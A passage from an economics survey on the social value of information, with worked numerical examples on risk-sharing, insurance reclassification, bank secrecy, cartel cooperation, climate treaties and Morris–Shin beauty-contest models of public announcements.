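Under this argument, some people could still gain while others lose. Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, shows that everyone loses if the economy has a *representative agent*, meaning that people's combined demand for consumption in each state equals the demand of one imaginary person who owns all the wealth. This holds, for instance, if everyone has the same square-root utility, because moving wealth from one person to another then leaves total demand unchanged. The imaginary person is indifferent to the forecast, since he consumes the whole harvest either way. An economist who judged the forecast by its effect on him would conclude that it was harmless, although it had hurt every real person. Cara and Dan's economy has a representative agent, who consumes 10 tonnes every year.

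Everyone also loses from a better forecast if total output is the same in every state and people hold different endowments, even if their attitudes to risk differ. Each person then consumes his expected endowment given the news, as in the first table, so the better forecast only makes his consumption less certain.

Real markets are incomplete, so the forecast may help. Gottardi and Rahi (2012), in *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets*, separate two effects. News still destroys chances to share risk, but people can also use it to choose better hedges against the uncertainty that remains. They too call the second the Blackwell effect.

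Their example has two people, four equally likely states and only two assets. Two shocks move income between the people, and each state is one combination of the shocks. For illustration, suppose that the large shock moves 3 units and the small one 1, and that each asset pays 3 in one state and costs its holder 1 in another. Each person's utility depends only on the average and variance of their consumption. The average never changes, so both people prefer a lower variance.

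| Announced before trade | Variance of each person's consumption |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8 |
| The small shock | 1 |
| The large shock | 9 |

Without trade, the variance would be 10. If nothing is announced, the two assets hedge the large shock fairly well and the small one not at all. Announcing the small shock therefore removes no insurance, and it lets traders hedge the large shock fully. Announcing the large shock removes their insurance against it and lets them hedge the small one fully, which leaves them worse off.

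Gottardi and Rahi then prove that the example is typical. If markets are sufficiently incomplete, almost every economy has one small change in information that makes everyone better off and another that makes everyone worse off. A planner limited to the same assets and information could make any change benefit everyone by choosing people's portfolios for them. Markets may fail to do so because the news also changes asset prices. The effect of information can also depend heavily on which assets exist. *Value of Information with Sequential Futures Markets* (1981) finds that better information can help or hurt when people can trade only futures, but almost surely helps when they can also trade options.

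### Genetic tests and reclassification

Health news creates the same problem for a person who buys insurance one year at a time. He may learn something that moves him into a class of customers who are charged more, a danger economists call *reclassification risk*. An ordinary policy pays for his treatment this year but doesn't cover the rise in his premiums.

Suppose everyone has an income of 100 and square-root utility, and an illness costs 64. One person in four carries a gene that raises the chance of the illness to 50 per cent. For everyone else the chance is 10 per cent, so the average is 20 per cent. If nobody can test for the gene, insurers that break even charge 12.8 for full cover, and each person keeps 87.2.

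If a test exists and insurers see the results, carriers pay 32 and non-carriers pay 6.4. Everyone is still fully insured against the illness, but nobody is insured against being a carrier. For someone who doesn't yet know their result, this arrangement is worth 86.8, slightly less than having no test.

A law could forbid insurers to use the results, but its effect depends on whether people must buy insurance. Suppose customers know their own results and insurers offer only full cover, at one price. A non-carrier who goes without insurance faces a gamble worth 92.2 to him, more than the 87.2 he would keep by paying the average premium. So non-carriers leave, and the price rises to 32 for the carriers who remain.

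| Who knows the test result | Rule for buying insurance | Value to someone not yet tested |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Voluntary | 87.2 |
| Customers and insurers | Voluntary | 86.8 |
| Customers only | Voluntary | 85.8 |
| Customers only | Compulsory, at one price | 87.2 |

The third row shows the reverse of the usual Hirshleifer effect. Once customers know their results, showing those results to insurers raises the value from 85.8 to 86.8, because non-carriers can then buy cover at a price they are willing to pay. If insurers could sell partial cover, non-carriers would buy some, and the gap between the two values would be smaller. Showing insurers the results does harm only if the alternative is that customers don't know them either, or must stay in the pool.

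Letting people keep their results private may not be enough. Someone with a good result will show it to get the lower premium. If customers cannot prove that they have never been tested, insurers will suspect anyone who shows no result. Everyone then has an incentive to take the test, and only carriers stay silent, so the outcome is the one in the second row.

The test may also have medical value. If it lets carriers take precautions that cut their expected cost of illness by a little over 4 per cent, open results are better than no test. If people could buy long-term cover before being tested, they would get the full medical benefit without losing any insurance.

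All these values are for people who don't yet know their results. After the test, three people in four know they are non-carriers. They keep 93.6 if insurers see the results and 87.2 if everyone must pay one price, so they would vote to show insurers the results, even though they would have voted against it before the test.

### Banks that keep secrets

A bank deposit is a kind of insurance, because the depositor can withdraw a fixed sum however the bank's loans perform. Dang, Gorton and colleagues argue in *Banks as Secret Keepers* (2017) that banks can offer this insurance only because outsiders cannot easily find out what the loans are worth.

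Here is their model with numbers that satisfy its assumptions. A saver has 10 today and will urgently need 7 next year. A firm needs 5 today for a project that will pay 10 in two years with probability 0.8, and nothing otherwise. If the saver funds the project, he has 5 left and will be 2 short next year. A second saver will arrive then with 10 and will need 7 the year after. She could help him, but she isn't there today to sign a contract.

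If the firm sells shares to an investor, he can sell them to another buyer next year. By then the buyer can tell whether the project will succeed, so the investor gets the shares' full value if it will and nothing if it won't. One time in five he will be 2 short, so he asks the firm for a higher return to compensate.

A bank can do better. It takes 10 from the first saver and lends 5. Next year it takes 10 from the second saver and pays the first saver 7 however the project is doing, which leaves 8 in the bank. It promises the second saver 8 if the project fails and 10.5 if it succeeds, an average of 10. Both savers always get at least the 7 they need.

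This works only if the second saver doesn't know how the project is going. If she knew it would fail, she would keep her 10 instead of depositing it to get back 8. Finding out would be worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to her. If an investigation costs more than that, she won't bother. If it costs only 0.2, the bank has to leave her at least 9 when the project fails. It can do this by paying the first saver 6 instead of 7, or by lending the firm 4 instead of 5. So easier access to information means less insurance for savers or less credit for firms.

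Dang and colleagues conclude that banks will fund projects that are unlikely to fail or hard for outsiders to evaluate, and that risky or transparent firms will raise money more cheaply in capital markets. A regulator deciding how much of a bank's stress test results to publish faces a related trade-off.

The model assumes that the bank cannot interpret the details it hides. The bank knows that the project was worth funding but not whether it will fail. The model therefore does not justify secrecy by a banker who knows that his loans have gone bad and hides this to keep taking deposits. Such secrecy may also keep bad projects going.

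### Trade between countries

Prices can provide insurance even without a contract. If a country has a poor harvest, its exports become scarce, so each unit buys more foreign goods. *Can global uncertainty promote international trade?* (Baley, Veldkamp and Waugh, 2020) shows that this insurance can work better when countries know less about each other.

In their model, each of two countries produces its own good and wants to consume both. Each knows its own output and receives a noisy signal of the other's. Firms must ship their exports before they know the price, which depends on how much each country sends. If foreign firms learn that the home country has had a bad year, they expect little in return for their goods and ship less. If they don't know, they ship the usual amount, and the home country gets more foreign goods just when it is poor. In a good year, the home country gets fewer imports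 than it would if foreign firms knew, but it needs them less.

Uncertainty also raises the average return on exports. Suppose each country exports either 1 or 3 units, with equal probability. A country's *terms of trade*, the foreign goods it receives per unit exported, equal the other country's exports divided by its own. If the two always export the same amount, the terms of trade are always 1. If they choose independently, the ratio is 1 half the time, 3 a quarter of the time and 1/3 a quarter of the time, which averages 4/3. The average is above 1 for both countries because the ratio can rise far above 1 but cannot fall below zero.

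More variable terms of trade are also riskier, which discourages exports. The net effect on trade depends on how easily consumers can substitute one country's good for the other's. Baley and colleagues find that trade rises steadily with uncertainty when substitution is hard, but falls over much of the range of uncertainty when substitution is easy.

The mechanism differs from Hirshleifer's because the signals are not public and prices, rather than contracts, provide the insurance. In the simulations where substitution is hard, the two countries' utilities also move more closely together as uncertainty grows, a common sign of shared risk. The model omits the fixed costs of starting to export, so it applies best to countries that already trade with each other.

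The evidence on trade does not clearly support the model. Baley and colleagues discuss research by Claudia Steinwender, who found that the transatlantic telegraph lowered cotton prices and made them less volatile, as the model predicts, but also increased cotton imports from the United States. The increase contradicts their main case if the telegraph mainly carried news about cotton supply or demand. It doesn't if the news was about the quality of particular shipments, because the model concerns uncertainty about whole economies.

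## Models of cooperation: public information that removes the reason to cooperate

Cara and Dan could share their harvests only under a binding agreement. Countries and cartel members often have no court to enforce one. They can still cooperate if they deal with each other repeatedly, because anyone who cheats loses the later benefits of cooperating. Whether they cheat depends on how much they can gain now and how much they would lose later.

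Information can change both amounts. News about circumstances, such as demand or the weather, often weakens cooperation because it can show people when they would gain most from cheating. News about actions usually strengthens cooperation by helping people catch whoever cheated.

### A shared lake

Eva and Finn fish the same lake. Each season, each either keeps to an agreed limit or overfishes. If both keep to it, each earns 1, and if both overfish, each earns 0. If only one overfishes, the other loses 3, and the one who overfishes earns 1 plus whatever the extra catch sells for. In half the seasons, at random, a travelling buyer pays 2.5 for the extra catch. In the rest it sells for nothing. Economists call this kind of problem a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, where keeping to the limit is cooperating and overfishing is defecting.

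Eva and Finn value a payoff next season at 0.6 times the same payoff now (their *discount factor*). They see each other's catch when the season ends, and once either has overfished, both will overfish for ever. Breaking the agreement therefore reduces the value of the offender's future payoffs by 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 1.5.

If neither knows whether the buyer is coming, overfishing brings an extra 1.25 on average. That is less than 1.5, so both keep to the limit every season and each earns 1. If they can read on a public notice at the harbour before each season whether he will come, both overfish when he is coming, because each gains an extra 2.5 and loses at most 1.5. They keep to the limit in the other seasons, and their average payoff falls from 1 to 0.5.

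No other plan would sustain cooperation in the tempting seasons. The best future Finn could promise Eva, without doing worse himself than if both overfished forever, would be worth only about 2.4 to her, which is too little to stop her overfishing. The notice does no harm if it is posted after the boats return, because nobody can act on it by then.

The effect of the notice depends on how much the two care about the future:

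| Discount factor | Average payoff without the notice | Average payoff with it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.56 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.56 to 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

Impatient players gain from the notice because it lets them cooperate when they have nothing to gain by cheating. Without it, they could never trust each other. Very patient players cooperate whatever they learn.

An unreliable notice can do more harm than a perfect one. Suppose the discount factor is 0.6 again and the notice is right 65 per cent of the time. After a forecast that the buyer will come, overfishing brings 0.65 × 2.5 = 1.63 on average, so both overfish. Cooperation is then possible in only half the seasons, which reduces the loss from ending it to 0.75. After a forecast that the buyer won't come, overfishing still brings 0.35 × 2.5 = 0.88 on average, so they overfish then too and earn nothing. This assumes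 that both follow the same plan and neither randomises. A notice that is right at most 60 per cent of the time does no harm, and one that is right at least 70 per cent of the time leaves them with 0.5.

If only Eva sees a perfect forecast, and Finn knows that she does, cooperation also ends completely. Eva would overfish whenever the buyer came. If Finn kept to the limit, he would earn 1 in half the seasons and lose 3 in the rest. He can't tell which seasons are which, so he always overfishes. Making Eva's forecast public would raise each of their payoffs from 0 to 0.5.

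News about how long the relationship will last can do similar harm. Suppose that Eva and Finn are perfectly patient, but after each season there is a 40 per cent chance that the lake closes for good. The threat is still worth 1.5, and without a notice about the buyer they cooperate until the lake closes, for an average total of 2.5 each. If they learn before each season whether it is the last, they overfish in the last one and the average total falls to 1.5. If they learn at the outset how many seasons remain, they earn nothing. Both will overfish in the last season, so neither has a reason to hold back in the one before, and so on back to the first. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) discusses Kloosterman's more general finding that better information about future conditions can prompt cheating today by revealing that cooperation will be worth less.

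### Price wars in booms

The best-known model of this kind concerns firms that keep prices high without a formal agreement. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, assume that the firms all learn the current level of demand before they set their prices. A firm gains more from undercutting the others when current demand is higher, but the punishment stays the same because it is the loss of future profits, which depend on average demand.

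Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost and have a discount factor of 0.6. If the lower of their prices is $p$, customers buy $s - p$ units, where $s$ is 4 in a slump and 8 in a boom, with equal probability. A monopolist would charge 2 in a slump and 4 in a boom, for profits of 4 and 16. If both firms charged these prices, either could slightly undercut the other in a boom and take its profit of 8. The firm would then lose its half of the average profit of 10 in every later period, but the present value of that loss is only (0.6/0.4) × 5 = 7.5. The highest boom price at which neither firm gains by undercutting is 2, the same as the slump price.

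In larger booms the price would have to be lower still. The 1984 draft, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, also considers firms that can choose only between the monopoly price and the competitive one. Like Eva and Finn, these firms stop cooperating entirely when the temptation is too great.

As evidence, Rotemberg and Saloner cite railroads in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and the price of cement. Later tests have typically favoured a rival theory in which prices fall after demand falls, according to Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (2026).

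That paper asks what an intermediary who knows current demand should tell the firms if he wants to maximise their joint profit. Under its assumptions, he should disclose demand exactly when it is below some cutoff, and otherwise disclose only that it is above the cutoff. Firms that know demand is low have little temptation to cheat, and they can use the information to set a better price. In the example demand has only two levels, so he has to mix a few slumps in with the booms:

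| What the firms learn before setting prices | Price in a slump | Price in a boom | Average joint profit | Average consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The level of demand | 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6.5 |
| That there is a slump, in 91% of slumps | 2 (3.84 if not told) | 3.84 | 9.8 | 5.2 |

Consumer surplus is the amount customers would have been willing to pay beyond what they did pay. Compared with telling the firms nothing, announcing demand lowers their profit by 1 but raises consumer surplus by 3.5. The announcement has negative value for the cooperating firms and positive value for society, because the firms' cooperation was at the customers' expense.

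Sugaya and Wolitzky relate their model to RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. The US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024. The comparison is limited because a software company may not aim to maximise its clients' joint profit. The result also depends on what the firms are uncertain about. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite work by Harrington and Ortner in which full disclosure maximises the firms' profit when each firm's demand varies but total demand does not.

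### Information about what others did

So far, everyone has always been able to see who cheated. If each catch on the lake were discovered only with some probability, the expected loss from overfishing would be 1.5 times that probability. Without a notice about the buyer, Eva and Finn could then cooperate only if they detected at least five in six violations.

Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proves a general version. When the players' signal of past actions becomes more informative in Blackwell's sense, the set of payoffs they can sustain expands or stays the same. The proof resembles the easy half of Blackwell's theorem. If everyone sees the same signal, the players can agree to add noise to it publicly and then behave exactly as they did before. This argument fails when each player sees a private signal, because nobody can make him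 act on a noisier version of it. Like Ann in the card game, he cannot convince the others that he will ignore what he knows.

The timing of reports matters as well as their accuracy. Suppose Eva and Finn see each other's catches only after every second season. Either can then overfish twice before the other reacts, for a gain of 1.25 + 0.6 × 1.25 = 2. The punishment now starts in the third season and lowers the overfisher's payoff by only 0.9, so cooperation collapses. A delay before AI developers notice that a rival has changed course can weaken restraint in the same way.

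Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) show in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* that this reasoning can fail when monitoring is imperfect. If the interest rate is low, so that players are patient, reporting accumulated information sooner makes cooperation harder.

To see why, suppose Eva and Finn are very patient and can detect overfishing only through a warden's test of the fish stock. The test gives a bad result in 10 per cent of seasons if both keep to the limit and in 60 per cent if one overfishes. After a bad result, both overfish for a while as punishment. Overfishing raises the chance of punishment by 50 percentage points, so each must lose 2.5 from a punishment to offset the gain of 1.25 from overfishing. False alarms trigger the punishment 10 per cent of the time, so each loses 0.25 per season on average and is left with 0.75.

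Now the warden reports every two seasons, and Eva and Finn punish only if both results are bad. The chance of this is 1 per cent if both cooperate throughout and 6 per cent if one of them overfishes once. The punishment must now be a loss of 25, but false alarms reduce their payoff on average by only 1 per cent of that every two seasons, or 0.125 per season, which leaves them with 0.875.

The delay is essential because if a good first result came out early, both would know that no punishment could follow and would overfish in the second season. The scheme also requires a discount factor of about 0.97 or more, since otherwise they have too little future income to lose.

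### Cartels that keep secrets from their own members

Members of a European graphite cartel passed round a calculator into which each secretly typed its own sales, so that everyone saw only the total. Each firm could work out its own market share but nobody else's. This secrecy conflicts with the usual claim in antitrust textbooks that cartels benefit when members can see each other's prices and sales. Sugaya and Wolitzky note in their 2018 paper that the cartel was plainly illegal, so its members were very unlikely to be hiding their sales to comply with the law.

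Sugaya and Wolitzky explain that information about what rivals did can also reveal market conditions. Suppose each firm has a home market where its costs are lowest, and all have agreed to stay out of each other's. A firm can notice a rival selling to its customers, and set its own price at home, without seeing any sales figures. But if demand tends to persist, publishing last month's sales shows each firm which foreign markets are worth invading this month, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. They prove that, under these conditions, better information about rivals never makes the agreement easier to sustain and can mean that only more patient firms can sustain it.

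If firms sometimes fail to notice an invasion, more information also helps them detect it. In one of the paper's examples, with two markets, cooperation is easiest at an intermediate level of transparency, because firms with no information rarely catch an invader who fails to win any customers, and fully informed firms know exactly when to invade. That level is lower when demand is more persistent, because firms can then infer a lot about this month's demand from even a vague report about last month's.

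Secrecy can help even if costs and demand never change. Suppose an incumbent is willing to charge a low price this month only if it can charge a high one next month, but the high price would tempt a rival to enter. If the rival sees the low price, it knows the high price is coming and can enter then. A mediator can have the incumbent alternate between the two prices without telling the rival which months have the high price. The rival then never thinks a high price is more likely than not, so it stays out. The paper's proof covers only a very narrow range of discount factors, around 0.148, so it shows that the effect is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

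The evidence from cartels is suggestive. Several divided up home markets and also shared only aggregate figures, but Sugaya and Wolitzky call the statistical link between the two practices weak and don't rule out other explanations. They have also shown that full transparency is best for firms in other settings, such as when firms compete by choosing quantities and demand is linear.

*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) studies a bidding ring that hid the winning bid from the members chosen to lose whenever it feared that one of them might defect. Suppose a contract costs 80 to fulfil, and a loser who cheats forfeits future contracts worth 10. If he knows the planned winning bid, the ring can't set it above 90, or he would undercut it. If the ring secretly picks 90 or 100 at random, he can bid just under 90 and gain 10, or bid just under 100 and have an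 even chance of gaining 20. Either way, his expected gain is no more than the 10 he would forfeit, so he doesn't cheat, and the average winning bid rises to 95.

### Treaties signed behind a veil of uncertainty

Countries negotiating a climate treaty may not know how much each will benefit from it. Na and Shin (1998) argue in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* that this ignorance can help them agree. In their three-country model, all three join if they negotiate before learning who will benefit most, but learning this first can break up the coalition and lower their total expected payoff.

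Suppose three countries can each cut pollution, and cutting $q$ units costs a country $q^2/2$. Each unit cut anywhere will be worth 0 to one country, 1 to another and 2 to the third. Members of a treaty choose the cuts that maximise their combined payoff, and they do not pay one another.

If nobody knows which country is which, each expects a unit cut to be worth 1. If all three join a treaty, each cuts 3 units and expects 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. If one country left, it would cut only 1 unit and the other two would respond by cutting 2 each, so the country that left would expect 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. It gains nothing by leaving, so the treaty holds.

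If the values are known, the country with nothing to gain won't pay 4.5 to benefit the other two. A treaty between those two would still require each to cut 3 units, so the country with the smaller benefit would get 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, compared with 2.5 without a treaty. It therefore leaves as well. Each country then acts alone, and the average payoff is about 2.2 instead of 4.5. In this example, two countries can sustain a treaty only if the smaller benefit is at least 71 per cent of the larger. Na and Shin likewise conclude that coalitions form more easily among similar countries, and countries are more alike before they learn how much each will benefit.

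Side payments can remove the problem. The three countries would get 0, 4.5 and 6 by leaving a full treaty, a total of 10.5, while the treaty produces 13.5, so the countries that benefit most can pay the others to stay. Toshiyuki Fujita extended Na and Shin's model to any number of countries, with a different assumption about side payments, and found that it made little difference whether countries negotiated before or after learning.

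Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, separates uncertainty about how benefits are distributed from *systematic* uncertainty about how large they are for everyone. Suppose a unit of cuts will be worth either 0.5 to each of the three countries or 1.5 to each, with equal probability. The countries remain alike whatever they learn, so the treaty among all three still holds, and they can cut more when cuts are worth more. Learning the value before they negotiate raises the average payoff from 4.5 to 5.6.

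Learning how much pollution cuts are worth can hurt countries even when they are all alike, if it leads fewer to sign a treaty. Suppose ten countries each decide whether to cut pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut is worth the same to every country, either 3 or 6 with equal probability. Treaty members will act only if their combined benefit from one more cut exceeds 10. A treaty attracts just enough members to meet this condition, since any extra member could leave and still benefit from the others' cuts.

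| Value of each cut to every country | Members | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 3 | 4 | 80 |
| Known to be 6 | 2 | 100 |
| Unknown, 4.5 on average | 3 | 105 |

The total averages 90 with the news, because the fewest countries act when action is worth the most. Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, find that full or partial learning about the damage from climate change generally lowers the global welfare a treaty can achieve.

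These models ignore risk aversion. Boucher and Bramoullé (2010), in *Providing Global Public Goods under Uncertainty*, include it and find that the effect of uncertainty depends on the treaty's purpose. When countries contribute to something they all value, uncertainty lowers signatories' efforts but may increase their number, and it may raise welfare overall. When countries are trying to reduce a shared harm, uncertainty tends to reduce membership, and reducing the uncertainty before they negotiate may greatly raise welfare. Uncertainty about where a dangerous threshold lies can also undermine cooperation, as it has in laboratory experiments.

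## Models of coordination: when people overreact to a public signal

Many forecasters each publish a figure for next year's inflation. Each wants to be right but also earns a bonus for being close to the other forecasts. They all read the statistics office's early estimate, and each has some evidence of her own. A better official estimate can make their forecasts worse, even though they have no risks to insure and no agreement to break.

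The forecasters illustrate the model that Morris and Shin built in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) to study announcements by central banks and other official bodies. Morris and Shin call it a beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investors to entrants in a newspaper competition who try to pick the faces that other entrants will pick.

### How much weight the official estimate gets

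Let $\theta$ be the true inflation rate and $f_i$ the figure that forecaster $i$ publishes. Her loss is

$$(1-r)(f_i-\theta)^2 + r(L_i-\bar L)$$

where $L_i$ is the average squared distance between her forecast and everyone else's, $\bar L$ is the average of $L_i$ over all forecasters, and $r$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on closeness. The bonuses come out of a fixed pool, so one forecaster's gain from closeness is a loss to the others. For the group as a whole, only accuracy matters. If everyone knew $\theta$, everyone would publish it, and that would also be best for the group.

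Instead, each forecaster sees the official estimate $y$ and a private signal $x_i$. Both equal $\theta$ plus an independent, normally distributed error. The *precision* of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The official estimate has precision $a$, and each private signal has precision $b$. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would give the official estimate a weight of $a/(a+b)$ and her own signal the rest.

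Minimising her loss, a forecaster publishes $1-r$ times her estimate of $\theta$ plus $r$ times her estimate of the average forecast. Suppose the others give their private signals a weight of $k$. Their private errors cancel out in the average, which is therefore $k\theta + (1-k)y$. Her best weight on her own signal is then $(1-r+rk)\,b/(a+b)$. In equilibrium this must equal $k$, which gives

$$k = \frac{b(1-r)}{a+b(1-r)}$$

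She treats her own signal as if its precision were only $b(1-r)$. The official estimate gets a weight of $a/(a+b(1-r))$, which is more than accuracy alone would justify by

$$\frac{abr}{(a+b)(a+b(1-r))}$$

For example, suppose both signals have a precision of 1, the official estimate is 2 per cent, and Gwen's own evidence points to 4. Her best estimate is 3. She expects the others' evidence to average 3 too, but they have also seen the official 2, so she expects their average estimate to be 2.5. By the same reasoning, she expects their average guess about one another's estimates to be 2.25, and each further step is closer to 2. If $r$ is 0.75, she publishes 2.4. She has read the evidence correctly, but she publishes a figure below her best estimate because the official figure is the better guide to what other people will publish.

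The expected squared error of a forecast is $k^2/b$ from private errors plus $(1-k)^2/a$ from the official error, or

$$\frac{a+b(1-r)^2}{(a+b(1-r))^2}$$

With $r = 0.75$ and $b = 1$, this gives:

| Precision of the official estimate | Most accurate weight on it | Weight in equilibrium | Loss with the most accurate weight | Loss in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no estimate) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
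| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

An official estimate with a precision of 1/8 raises the expected loss by a third. The estimate's error has a variance of 8, and because everyone gives the estimate a weight of one third, the error contributes 8/9 to the expected loss. The loss falls back to its level without an estimate only when the precision reaches 1/2.

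Differentiating the loss shows that it rises with $a$ only while

$$a < b(2r-1)(1-r)$$

A more precise public signal can do harm only if people care more about matching each other's actions than about accuracy ($r > 1/2$), and if their private signals are much more precise than the public one. If people have no private information, a more precise public signal always helps. More precise private signals always help too, although they can turn a useful public signal into a harmful one.

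An office that can choose any precision up to some maximum should therefore publish either its best estimate or nothing. In the example, it should publish nothing if its maximum is 0.4 and its best estimate if its maximum is 0.6. Morris and Shin relate this to the choice between early, noisy statistics and later, better ones. They report that Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures over concern that noise in the monthly figures was making financial markets too volatile.

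### How poor the public signal has to be

Svensson (2006) accepted the mathematics but argued, in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, that it supports openness. The expression $(2r-1)(1-r)$ has a maximum of 1/8, at $r = 0.75$, so more public precision can do harm only if the public signal is less than one eighth as precise as each person's private signal. If $r$ is 5/8 or 7/8, it must be less than about one eleventh as precise. Svensson thinks this very unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on collecting and analysing data than any private forecaster. He also cites Christina and David Romer's finding that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones.

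He also compares publishing with staying silent. A public signal is better than none if $a$ exceeds $b(2r-1)$, which is always less than $b$, so a public signal as precise as the private ones is always better than silence. Complete silence is also unrealistic, because people always have some public information. If they already have enough to pass the low point in the table, any improvement in it helps.

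Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted these conclusions in a reply under the same title, but pointed out that the public signal may still need to be quite precise if $r$ is close to 1. At $r = 0.95$, for instance, it must be at least 90 per cent as precise as the private signals to be better than having no public signal.

Their main reply was that errors may not be independent, since a mistaken conventional wisdom can affect both private forecasters and the central bank. In their example, $r$ is 0.5 and two people have private signals that share part of their error. The bank has two sources, one of which also contains the shared error. It can publish either the best average of both sources or only the source without the shared error.

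| What the bank publishes | Variance of its error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.50 |
| The best average of both sources | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Only the independent source | 1 | 0.35 |

The more precise announcement does worse because it repeats an error people have already made. The wish to conform isn't the main reason, since even if people cared only about accuracy, the more precise announcement would leave a loss of 0.375, against 0.333 for the other. Either announcement is also better than none. Svensson adds that the result depends on how strongly the shared error affects the bank's source. He suggests the effect should be half as strong as the example assumes, because the bank could achieve that by averaging private signals. The more precise announcement then reduces the loss to 0.20.

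Morris and colleagues also worry that the more a central bank's announcements shape what people believe, the more the market signals it uses to judge the economy will reflect its own views. The forecaster example shows how large this effect could be. With no official estimate, the forecasters' private errors cancel out and their average forecast is exactly right. An official estimate with a precision of 1/8 gives that average an expected squared error of 0.89. In practice, private errors are unlikely to cancel out completely.

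A central bank can also use its information to change its policy. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, add this option to the model and find that it considerably strengthens Morris and Shin's case against disclosure. Svensson's bound of one eighth applies to a bank that can only make announcements.

### How much coordination is efficient

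Each forecaster earns a bonus for being close to the others' forecasts, but the group gains nothing from that closeness. In other settings, the group may benefit when people act alike. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, study a broad class of models that covers both cases and compare two numbers.

The *equilibrium degree of coordination*, $c$, is the amount by which a person raises her own action when she expects the average action to be 1 higher. For the forecasters it equals $r$. The *socially optimal degree of coordination*, $c^*$, is the value of $c$ that a planner would want if he could tell people how to respond to their signals but couldn't pass one person's signal to another.

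The planner has to weigh two kinds of error. An error in the public signal moves everyone in the same direction, while errors in private signals scatter people around the average. Angeletos and Pavan show that

$$c^* = 1 - \frac{\text{social cost of common error}}{\text{social cost of scatter}}$$

where each cost is per unit of variance. If the two cost the same, as they do for the forecasters, $c^*$ is zero and each signal should get the weight its precision deserves. If scatter costs more, people should lean towards the public signal.

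Suppose people would act efficiently if they knew the state. The expected loss, measured in units of the cost of scatter, is then

$$\frac{(1-c^*)a+b(1-c)^2}{(a+b(1-c))^2}$$

This is Morris and Shin's formula when $c^* = 0$ and $c = r$. It follows that more public precision can hurt only if $c$ is more than halfway from $c^*$ to 1. Some excess coordination is therefore harmless in this respect. The next table keeps people's behaviour fixed at $c = 0.75$ and private precision at 1, and changes only what coordination is worth to society:

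| Socially optimal coordination | Loss with no public signal | Loss at public precision 1/8 | Loss at public precision 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

An observer who saw only how people respond to their signals could not tell these four cases apart. Evidence that markets react strongly to announcements therefore doesn't show that the announcements do harm.

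Firms coordinate too little when investment has spillovers. Suppose each firm's return per unit invested is 0.7 times the state of technology, $\theta$, plus 0.3 times average investment, $K$, and investing $k$ costs $k^2/2$. A firm invests 0.3 more when it expects the average to be 1 higher, so $c$ is 0.3. It ignores how its investment raises other firms' returns. Once that benefit is counted, the optimal degree of coordination, $c^*$, is twice as high, at 0.6. Even if all firms knew $\theta$, each would invest only $\theta$, although $1.75\theta$ would be best for them jointly. A more precise public signal always makes them better off, even if it makes total investment respond more to errors in that signal.

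Competition between sellers of similar but not identical goods can have the same effect. Each seller wants a price near the average, much as the forecasters want to be close to one another. But when prices differ only because sellers have different information, buyers choose the wrong mix of goods. This makes scatter harmful enough that $c^*$ is greater than $c$, which is how Angeletos and Pavan explain Christian Hellwig and Mauro Roca's finding that public information always helps in models of this kind. By contrast, firms that choose quantities want to do the opposite of their rivals, and better public information can lower their combined profits.

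When people coordinate too little, private information may be the harmful kind. Suppose $c$ is 0.2, $c^*$ is 0.8 and the public signal has a precision of 1. If people also get private signals of the same precision, the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.26, because their actions differ more when they would do better to act alike. If $c$ equals $c^*$, and people would act efficiently if they knew the state, both kinds of information always help, for the same reason as in games with shared interests.

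Ui and Yoshizawa (2015), in *Characterizing social value of information*, give an exact condition for public or private information to help in models like these. They divide the variation in people's actions into a part common to everyone and a part specific to each person, and write welfare as a weighted sum of the two variances. The ratio of the weights is a key part of the condition. In their 2013 draft, they explain that better information of either kind increases the common part, while better public information reduces the individual part. So public information may do harm when individual variation has a large enough weight. They also correct Angeletos and Pavan's claims there about how private information affects competing firms' profits.

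### News that people would misuse even if it were perfect

The forecasters would act efficiently if they knew the true inflation rate. In other cases, people act inefficiently even when they know the state exactly, and better information can then hurt by moving them closer to that inefficient action.

Angeletos and Pavan give an example in which each investor's best choice doesn't depend on what others do. Part of the return on an investment is a real gain, and part comes at other people's expense. Suppose other people lose 80 cents for every dollar of the second part. If investors learn that this part is unusually high, they invest more, and the extra investment costs more than it is worth to society. News about the second part lowers welfare whenever others lose more than half of it, while news about the first part always raises welfare. Angeletos and Pavan suggest that a central bank may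 have reason to be vague if booms and slumps come mainly from such distortions.

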